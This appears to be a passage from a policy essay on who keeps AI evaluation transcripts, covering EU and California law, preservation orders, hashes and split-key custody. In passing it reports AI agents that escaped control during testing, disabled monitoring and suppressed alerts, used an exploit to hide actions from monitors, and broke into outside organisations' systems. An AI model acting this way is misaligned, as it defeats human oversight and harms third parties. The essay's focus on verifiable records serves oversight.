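Evaluators' access in 2026 was a partial step towards continuous verification. METR read the unedited reasoning of unreleased models at four companies, and outsiders worked with OpenAI's internal code. But even Apollo's four months of access fell far short of that. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, although Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to check this at Anthropic.

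The Hugging Face investigation shows how far current practice is from the highest level. The investigators relied on OpenAI to find the transcripts, attest that they were unredacted, and supply the model that read them. They had some good checks, such as tracing messages to transcripts, but they could not rule out a serious effort by the company to deceive them, and did not claim they could.

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details have to stay confidential, so they would not object to a 61-page private report in itself. A week before publishing its risk report, METR sent a draft to four companies and made minor edits for accuracy, but it did not need their approval. This is close to the process Brundage and colleagues propose for correcting factual errors. OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol went well beyond correcting errors, even if OpenAI never used it.

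### What happens to the transcripts afterwards

None of the terms described above specifies who must keep the transcripts and for how long, or whether the evaluator may keep a copy. The contracts may cover these points, but the public descriptions focus on access, redaction and publication. A company could therefore honour every published promise about redaction and still delete the transcripts a month after the report came out.

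An evaluator that runs its own harness over an API probably has its own logs, unless its contract requires it to return or destroy them. One that works on a company laptop may have no records unless its contract, like the European clinical-trial rules, guarantees a full copy before access ends. If OpenAI considered the Hugging Face transcripts too sensitive for METR to take away, it could give an encrypted copy to an outside host and split the key among several parties.

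The table compares the arrangements by where the records came from, who held them, and how much say the developer had over publication.

| Evaluation | Who wrote the main records | Who held them | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR for its own tests; the four companies for internal information | Probably METR for its tests; the companies for the rest | Could exit silently or redact non-public information; no approval of the public report |
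| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR's harness; OpenAI's servers for the model's side | Probably both | Had to approve the post; could block conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI's systems and the agents themselves; Hugging Face for its own logs | OpenAI; Hugging Face for its own logs | Could redact non-public information; the investigators noted important redactions |
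| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI for internal material; the two researchers for their findings | OpenAI, on devices that stayed on its premises | Could redact the public summary; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | Not clear from the published terms | Not clear from the published terms | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
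| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI for existing records; Apollo for new tests | OpenAI for existing records; not clear for new tests | Can request redactions and decline attestations; Apollo can explain the effects |
| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Mostly OpenAI; the assessors for new analysis | OpenAI for existing records; not clear for new analysis | Can redact confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
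| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Anthropic for existing records; Accenture for its evaluations | Not clear from the published terms | Not settled; evaluators can report incidents |

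## What the law says about keeping AI evaluation records

The published terms of current evaluations don't say who must keep the transcripts afterwards. A statute could settle this for every developer at once, but most AI laws concentrate on what developers must publish or report. Where they deal with records, they can impose three different duties:

- *Retention:* keep the record for a set period.
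- *Access:* show the record to someone who is entitled to see it.
- *Deposit:* place a copy, or at least a hash, with somebody the developer cannot direct.

Suppose a developer stores the 400 transcripts on its own server. Under a retention duty, it must not delete the six in which the model exceeded its permissions, and under an access duty, it must produce them when a regulator asks. If it deletes the six and hands over the other 394, it breaches both duties, but the regulator may never find out. A record of all 400, deposited earlier with an independent custodian, would reveal the deletion.

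### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or policing, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Under the timetable the EU amended in 2026, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

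Article 12 logs mostly describe a system in use. Under Article 19 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Evaluation records fall mainly under Article 18, which requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation includes test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the 400 tests concerned a hiring system, the transcripts would probably count as test logs, so the provider would have to keep them for ten years, though it could delete its logs of decisions about real applicants much sooner.

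National authorities can demand both kinds of record. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is lower for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. The Act does not make altering a test log a separate offence.

Some biometric systems also need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that checks compliance before sale. The provider has to give the notified body a copy of the technical documentation with its application. That copy makes it possible to detect later changes, but the provider assembles it after the tests and could already have left out the six transcripts. For most other sensitive purposes, the provider checks its own compliance without a notified body.

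### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires a developer to document its testing of the model and the results, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also describe their evaluation strategies and adversarial testing in detail. These provisions require results and descriptions, so a developer could argue that they do not cover all 400 transcripts.

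The Act does require some developers to have another party hold a copy. Under Article 54, developers based outside the EU, including the large American companies, must each appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. But the representative works under a mandate from the developer and could be its own European subsidiary, so this arrangement can easily fail the direction condition for independent custody. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, however, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office.

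The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to keep their documentation for at least ten years and to send the AI Office a report on each model. The report should contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The Office can ask for a larger random sample.

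Once a transcript reaches the AI Office, the developer cannot delete that copy. This is the nearest thing to a deposit in the EU rules, but five samples are very few. If six of 400 transcripts show a violation, the chance that a random sample of five includes at least one of them is

1 − C(394, 5) / C(400, 5) ≈ 7.3%.

The developer should still disclose the six if they matter to the risk, but it is the first to judge whether they do. It also draws the sample from its own files, so the sample cannot include transcripts the developer has already removed.

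### Developers' records in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (2025) requires certain frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact these documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations such as failing to publish a required document or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

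The five-year rule covers only material that a developer removed from a published document. It does not require the developer to keep transcript 217 if the summary never quoted that transcript.

An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have done more. It would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their auditor's report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. They would also have had to show it to the Attorney General, but only on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

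New York's legislature addressed the problem more directly in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Developers would have had to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep it for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. This would have covered much of what a later reader needs, such as settings and instructions, but not necessarily the original transcripts, since a third party may be able to replicate a procedure without them. New York then amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53 before its start date of 1 January 2027, so the 2025 wording shows what lawmakers considered but isn't a reliable guide to what developers must now do.

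Illinois's SB 315 provides for compulsory annual independent audits from 2028. This ensures that an outsider sees some of the records each year, but does not guarantee that the outsider can keep copies. OpenAI, for example, keeps evaluators' devices on its premises.

### Auditors as custodians under California's AB 1405

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, makes the auditor responsible for keeping records. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered AI auditor must keep everything it gives the audited company under the act, and any documentation needed to demonstrate the basis of its results, for at least ten years. This is three years longer than the minimum for auditors of US public companies. Licensed accountants can satisfy the act's reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards, but the ten-year rule has no such exception.

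The audited company also receives the results and supporting documents. The company and the auditor therefore hold much of the same evidence, and either could expose a change made by the other. An auditor that rewrote the instructions in transcript 217 would risk being contradicted by the developer, which has an interest in proving that the original instructions were ambiguous.

The ten-year rule also gives auditors a reason to resist some contract terms. If a developer demanded that an auditor return or destroy all transcripts at the end of an audit, the auditor could reply that the law requires it to keep those that support its findings. It could make the same argument about working papers on a company laptop. However, the act does not specify where auditors must store their files, so an auditor could put them in a cloud account that the developer controls and still claim to be retaining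 them.

The act's independence rules might prevent some of these arrangements. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the matter under audit. But these rules concern the auditor's judgment and do not mention passwords, encryption keys or the power to delete files.

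It is also unclear which documents an auditor needs to "demonstrate the basis" of its results. If the auditor reports a violation, transcript 217 is clearly one of them. If it dismisses the six cases as faulty tests and reports no violation, it might argue that the other 394 transcripts are enough. The rules for financial auditors avoid this problem by expressly requiring them to keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions. AB 1405 requires the report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor, but the report goes to the audited company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it.

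California's Government Operations Agency will run the register. After receiving a report of a violation, it may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs from the auditor. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it a reasonable opportunity to contest the removal or cure the violation. An auditor that has destroyed its only copy of a transcript may be unable to cure the violation. The act also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a file was altered.

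The act's largest gap is that it does not require developers to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) confirms that an audit is not a condition of doing business in California. The act also covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test that only measures what a model can do, such as METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, may fall outside the act.

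### Independent verification organisations under SB 813

Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. It creates a voluntary status, called "independent verification organisation", for AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing risk. The state's procedures for suspending or ending this status must consider inadequate documentation, cybersecurity lapses and material misrepresentations in audit reports, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

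SB 813 sets only one fixed retention period, and it does not cover evaluation transcripts. A verification organisation must send the state and the legislature an annual report on matters such as its methods and funding. If it redacts the report, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement copies the rule for developers in SB 53.

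The criteria for becoming a verification organisation could matter more. They must cover whether an applicant is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency could reasonably decide that an organisation depends on a developer if the organisation keeps its archive in the developer's cloud account. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, a deadline brought forward by an executive order. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on the auditor register. The ban on unregistered audits still begins on 1 January 2029.

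Under SB 813, an audit is also relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. If a developer cites a favourable audit in its defence, the other side may want to see the records behind it. The developer therefore has a reason to want good records, at least if it expects them to support its case.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

The same executive order asked a group of experts whether frontier developers should have to host verification organisations inside their labs. Newsom released the group's recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A law requiring such testing would close the largest gap in AB 1405.

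The group also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article quotes Rif Saurous of METR as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that she has heard from evaluators who worry about whether companies will let them back in. An auditor that did not depend on the developer for its next assignment could more easily refuse to return or destroy a file.

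Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A shorter deadline would leave less time for records to disappear before the state learns of an incident. None of the reported recommendations deals with where evaluators should store their records or who could order their deletion. Embedding evaluators in the labs might even weaken custody if the evaluators could read more but take nothing out of the building. The recommendations are not law, and legislators can begin introducing bills when they return on 7 December.

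### The White House accord

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, but it has had some effect on access. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

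### Whether any of these instruments requires a deposit

None of these measures requires a developer to place its full evaluation record outside its control when the record is written. Under the EU rules for general-purpose models, some documents go to a representative and a few transcripts go to the AI Office. AB 1405 requires an outside auditor to keep the evidence it relied on, but does not require the developer to supply that evidence or commission the audit.

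| Instrument | Which records, and who keeps them | How long | Who can demand them | Copy outside the developer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider: test logs and reports; logs of use | Ten years; at least six months for logs of use | National authorities | Notified body in some cases; EU representative of a foreign provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
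| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer: description of tests and evaluation results | Ten years for the representative's copy | AI Office and national authorities | EU representative of a foreign developer | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory: safety documentation, including evaluations | At least ten years | AI Office | Sample transcripts at the AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
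| California SB 53 | Developer: information redacted from published documents | Five years | No separate right to demand the redacted material | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor: report and supporting documents | At least ten years | State agency, when investigating the auditor | Yes, if an audit takes place | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
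| California SB 813 | Verification organisation: information redacted from its annual report | Five years | State agency, under procedures still to come | Not a rule about the developer's records | Possible loss of status |
| White House accord | No record duty reported | None reported | Nobody, by law | None reported | None |

None of the penalties in the table is specific to tampering with an evaluation record. They apply to breaches of the instrument's rules in general. Older criminal laws cover some tampering. The federal obstruction offence that Congress created after the Enron scandal applies to AI companies as well as accountants. California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully destroy or conceal a record to keep it out of a trial or lawful investigation. Both offences require proof of what the person knew or intended, which is difficult when a company can point to a routine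 deletion policy.

### What an order to preserve evidence adds

Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, a company in a US court generally has to stop deleting relevant records, even if its usual policy is to delete them. A court can also order the company to keep specific records, and can punish it for contempt if it disobeys. If the company destroys evidence on purpose, the court may tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. For an AI developer, deliberately deleting transcripts could therefore do more damage than producing embarrassing ones.

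A federal court issued a very broad order of this kind against OpenAI in 2025, in a copyright case brought by news organisations. OpenAI had to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including conversations users had deleted, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2025). One user, Aidan Hunt, objected that this amounted to mass surveillance. Judge Ona Wang replied that she had only told a company to keep some of its own data, stored separately, for use in the lawsuit.

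Her description shows that a preservation order is a stronger form of retention. OpenAI had to store the logs separately but remained their custodian. Hunt also feared that the news organisations would get to read his conversations, which would have required a further order. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended in September 2025.

Litigants often ask for preservation and production together. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI asked a court to order the company to "preserve and produce" the complete chat logs and account records of one ChatGPT user. Production would give her a copy that OpenAI could not delete, but until then she would have to trust OpenAI to obey the order to preserve the records.

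A preservation duty also does not begin until someone foresees a lawsuit. It cannot restore records the company deleted before then, or create records the software never wrote. The duty falls on the parties to the case, so an evaluator that is not a party may keep deleting its own copies until it receives a subpoena, unless another law or contract forbids it. The developer's duty may still cover the evaluator's files if the developer has a contractual right to recall them.

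### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena created a duty to provide access, which gave the state a way to obtain information that OpenAI had not published.

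Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

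Bonta wants changes that include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Press accounts of the suit do not mention a request for a preservation order. OpenAI would have to preserve relevant evidence even without such an order. That duty probably began well before November, because a lawsuit was foreseeable by the time the state opened its investigation.

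Records are still central to the dispute. The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure from the company's own reports. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also argues nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

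If an agent switched off monitoring before it acted, there may be no monitoring record of what it did. Even if OpenAI obeyed every subpoena and preserved every file, it might still be unable to say whether 80 is the right number. The state would need other records of the same events, such as the logs of the companies the agents attacked.

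## The case for leaving records with the developer

Developers have good reasons to resist a law that would place their full evaluation records outside their control. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, attack instructions or personal data, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Suppose each keeper has a 1% chance each year of losing its copy to a thief. Over ten years, a single copy has a 9.6% chance of theft (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With two separate keepers, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 18.2%, so even an archive as secure as the developer would nearly double the risk.

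### Trade secrets and unreleased models

Competitors who obtained a transcript from an unreleased model could see what the model can do. If the transcript included the model's unedited reasoning, they could also use it to train a rival. Technical data can reveal the design as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They also warn that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

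Developers take the protection of confidential information seriously. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two measures under discussion: lab employees would watch embedded evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one lab could work at another at the same time. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It still withheld model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic said architectures have a high risk of leaking.

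An archive could leave out much of this material. A reader doesn't need the architecture or the word probabilities to see that the model in transcript 217 opened the second folder. The unedited reasoning is harder to leave out, because it may be the best evidence of why the model did so. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. If only the developer keeps the records, it can decide every such case in its own favour.

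### Hazardous content

Tests of dangerous capabilities may produce working attack code or steps towards a biological weapon. Records can also show how to defeat a developer's defences. During their pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw, a thief could have used the full record to evade the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

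Software flaws usually become less dangerous after a patch, so an archive could hold only the hashes of transcripts that reveal them and accept the full transcripts later. Waiting may not make transcripts with dangerous biological information any safer, because there may be no equivalent of a patch for a pathogen. For a few of these transcripts, the danger may outweigh the benefit of an outside copy. Most records don't pose this danger. Transcript 217, for example, shows a model repairing a program and opening a folder, which would give little help to someone planning an attack.

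### Personal data

Many tests use invented people and companies, but an agent that escapes its test may reach real ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model accessed a production database, meaning a database in everyday use. A transcript of such a run could contain customers' names and addresses.

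The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and often gives people a right to have their data erased. An archive built to prevent deletion makes these rules harder to follow. However, the right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal claims and for data that the law requires someone to keep. An archive could also encrypt each transcript with its own key and erase a person's data by destroying the key to that transcript, which would leave the others readable. The developer has the same privacy duties as an outside custodian, so this objection is a reason to keep fewer copies, not to prefer the developer as keeper.

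### Breaches at small organisations

A small evaluator can't spend as much on security as a leading AI company, so records may be less safe with it. Attacks on AI companies' suppliers in 2026 support this worry. Mercor, which hires specialists to help train AI models, was breached through a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects apps to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach led to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people and may have exposed developers' training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed customers' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

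One leak can make another easier. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group used a contractor's credentials and information from the Mercor leak to get into Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported in November 2026 that attackers had stolen users' prompts from three companies that host AI models. Stealing prompts is close to the theft that developers fear, because prompts are half of a transcript.

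None of these suppliers was an independent evaluator, and there seems to be no public record of anyone stealing transcripts from an independent evaluator in 2025 or 2026, though a small organisation might not notice such a theft. Keeping several developers' records in one place could also become a problem. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers incidents in which the three companies reportedly used one outside vendor. Those incidents involved failures to contain AI models, not stolen records, but a vendor that kept transcripts for all three would be a very attractive target.

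Large developers have had breaches too. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI took less than 72 hours and $3,000 worth of AI use to get from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). In October, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* adds that Cathedral's human researchers had first tried for a few days and failed. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so it has an interest in making the breach sound serious. Anthropic says nobody reached its source code or model weights, the numbers that make a model work.

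Whether a developer is safer than an evaluator therefore depends on where each keeps its transcripts. A developer might protect them as carefully as its model weights, or leave them in the same systems as its meeting notes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes fairly strict controls for a small organisation. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and certain sensitive files open only on authorised devices. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of security controls at one point in time and doesn't show that they worked over a longer period.

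### Cost

Storing text costs very little. At four bytes per token, 400 transcripts, each 10,000 tokens long, take up 16 megabytes in total. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for ten years costs about four cents. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged five million tokens each, they would take up 26 gigabytes and cost about $62 over the same period.

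Protecting and reading the records costs much more, as the bill for model access in the Hugging Face investigation suggests. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards for outside access also take time from staff who may be scarce. They suggest that developers and evaluators follow common standards to shorten negotiations, and that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the work.

A custodian doesn't have to read everything it stores, and an unread transcript can become important later. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure about its own models, and found the three intrusions. In one of them, Alspach reports, a model published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. If Anthropic had already deleted the transcripts, it might never have found out. But Anthropic was reviewing its own files,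 so the case supports keeping records more than moving them elsewhere.

### Candour

Staff may write less freely if they expect outsiders to keep all the records. An analyst who suspects that the instructions in a transcript were ambiguous might phone a colleague instead of writing a note, and the record would then lack accurate, useful information.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest case may be OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns. Jasmine Wang, also fired, warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely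 with outside safety groups "could be next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If OpenAI's staff have become more cautious, it is probably because they fear their employer rather than because METR keeps records.

The objection is also much weaker for transcripts than for notes and drafts, because the harness writes the same transcript no matter who stores it. A custodian could take the transcripts, the settings and the final reasons for each judgement, and leave early drafts with their authors, though its records would then sometimes lack an analyst's first doubts.

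### Depositing only a hash

Most of these objections are about outsiders reading the records or thieves stealing them. A developer can avoid both risks by keeping the transcripts and giving an outside witness a numbered list of 400 hashes.

This list is almost useless to a thief, except that someone who knew all of a transcript but a customer's ten-digit phone number could try every possible number until the hash matched. At a million attempts per second, this would take less than three hours. Adding a long random string to each transcript before hashing it prevents the attack, as long as the string stays secret.

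The arrangement meets the interference condition because the list would expose an edited or missing transcript when someone asked for it. It fails the direction and stake conditions because the developer is still the custodian.

The witness also can't restore a missing transcript. Transcript 217 is 10,000 tokens long, or about 320,000 bits of text, while its hash has only 256 bits. There are 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length but only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so on average 2³¹⁹⁷⁴⁴ files share each hash. Even a computer with unlimited speed could only list the matching files. Most would be gibberish, but a vast number would read like real transcripts, and in some of them the model would never open the second folder. The witness could use the hash to prove that a file the developer produced was not the original, but could not use it to find out what the original contained.

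### Splitting the key among three parties

An encrypted copy outside the developer's control can preserve the contents without letting any party read them alone. For example, the evaluator could encrypt the 400 transcripts, give the file to an outside host, and split the key so that any two of the developer, the evaluator and a regulator can open the file together.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to do this in 1979. It treats the key as the starting height of a straight line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 5 at each step, the developer gets the height after one step (12), the evaluator the height after two (17) and the regulator the height after three (22). Any two heights determine the line, so the developer and the evaluator can recover the key by calculating 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. The developer can't find the key from 12 alone, because it doesn't know how steep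 the line is. Real systems use huge numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so one height reveals nothing about the key.

| What happens | Result for the 400 transcripts |
|---|---|
| The developer refuses to help | The evaluator and the regulator can open the file and read all 400 |
| The evaluator closes down and loses its share | The developer and the regulator can still open the file, but either can now block the other |
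| Two parties refuse, or destroy their shares | The third party cannot read anything |
| The developer and the evaluator collude | They can read the file secretly or lock the regulator out, but cannot change the host's copy |
| The evaluator and the regulator collude | They can read the file without the developer's consent, and could leak it |
| Someone deletes the only encrypted copy | All three shares together recover nothing |

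The developer alone can neither read the stored copy nor block access to it. If one party loses its share, the other two should quickly recover the key, encrypt the file again and issue three new shares. Otherwise, the developer could block access by withholding its share. The host could make secret reading less likely by notifying all three parties whenever anyone retrieves the file.

A second encrypted copy with another provider would guard against deletion. It is less risky than a second readable copy, because a thief would also need two shares to read it. But one attack can hit several parties at once, so the three parties should not keep their shares on similar systems. The LiteLLM attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

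This design can meet all three conditions if the host takes no orders from the developer and has no financial tie to it. Encryption helps with the stake condition because the host can't tell which transcripts would embarrass which party. But the evaluator starts with the full key and the readable transcripts, so splitting the key protects the developer's secrets only once the evaluator has destroyed its copies of both. After that, the evaluator needs another party's help to look up any transcript. Before the evaluator destroys them, the regulator should help open a few transcripts at random to check that the key shares work and that the file contains the actual transcripts.

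### A sealed store on the developer's premises

If the transcripts are too sensitive to leave the building, the developer could house a locked machine that an outsider owns and administers. The harness would write to this machine, and the outsider would hold the passwords and regularly send hashes of the contents off site. Seals on the case would show whether anyone had opened it. Nuclear inspectors also place seals on equipment and material inside the plants they monitor.

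The developer could still refuse entry or destroy the machine, but the outsider would notice. The store therefore meets the interference condition, even though the transcripts might not survive. It meets the direction condition only if the outsider has a right of entry that the developer can't withdraw. Whether it meets the stake condition depends on who the outsider is.

Current on-site arrangements are weaker. METR's staff use company hardware at Anthropic, as they did at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend document review rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically, but these measures mainly control visitors and leave the records in the developer's custody. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers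 to demand records, while METR depends on Anthropic's agreement.

### A government custodian

Governments already store secrets about weapons, so a government body may be the best outside keeper for transcripts that contain hazardous biological information. If the evaluator sends its records there directly, the arrangement can meet the interference condition. It will usually meet the direction condition too, because a developer can't give a government orders, although it can lobby one.

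Governments are less likely to meet the condition that a custodian have no stake in what the records show. They may buy the developer's models or want their own country's AI companies to succeed. A regulator that has allowed a model's release also has some reason to hope the archive doesn't reveal violations it overlooked. Customers in other countries may trust the government even less than they trust the developer.

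Officials may also share sensitive records widely. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that a senior US official said Cathedral's report on Anthropic's weaknesses had circulated within the government, and that *The Washington Post* reviewed a draft. This is weak evidence against government custody, because the newspaper could have got the draft from Cathedral or someone else outside the government.

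### Outside custody of selected records

A developer could also deposit some transcripts and keep the rest. If it chose them itself, it could leave out the six with violations. It would be better if the developer first deposited hashes of all 400, and the evaluator then chose which transcripts to deposit. The evaluator would choose every transcript that its report relies on, plus 40 at random. If nobody had yet noticed the violations, the random 40 would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six.

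Custody of the chosen transcripts can meet all three conditions. The other transcripts are protected only by a hash, so if the developer loses one, nobody can recover it. An exemption for hazardous transcripts would also give the developer a reason to label embarrassing transcripts as hazardous. An outsider would have to check those labels, perhaps on the developer's premises.

Readers also need to know what the archive left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation was completed, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. Without such a statement, an auditor could not draw conclusions beyond what the record directly shows. A reader who found 40 clean transcripts would learn from the statement that they came from a set of 400 and why the developer had left out the others.
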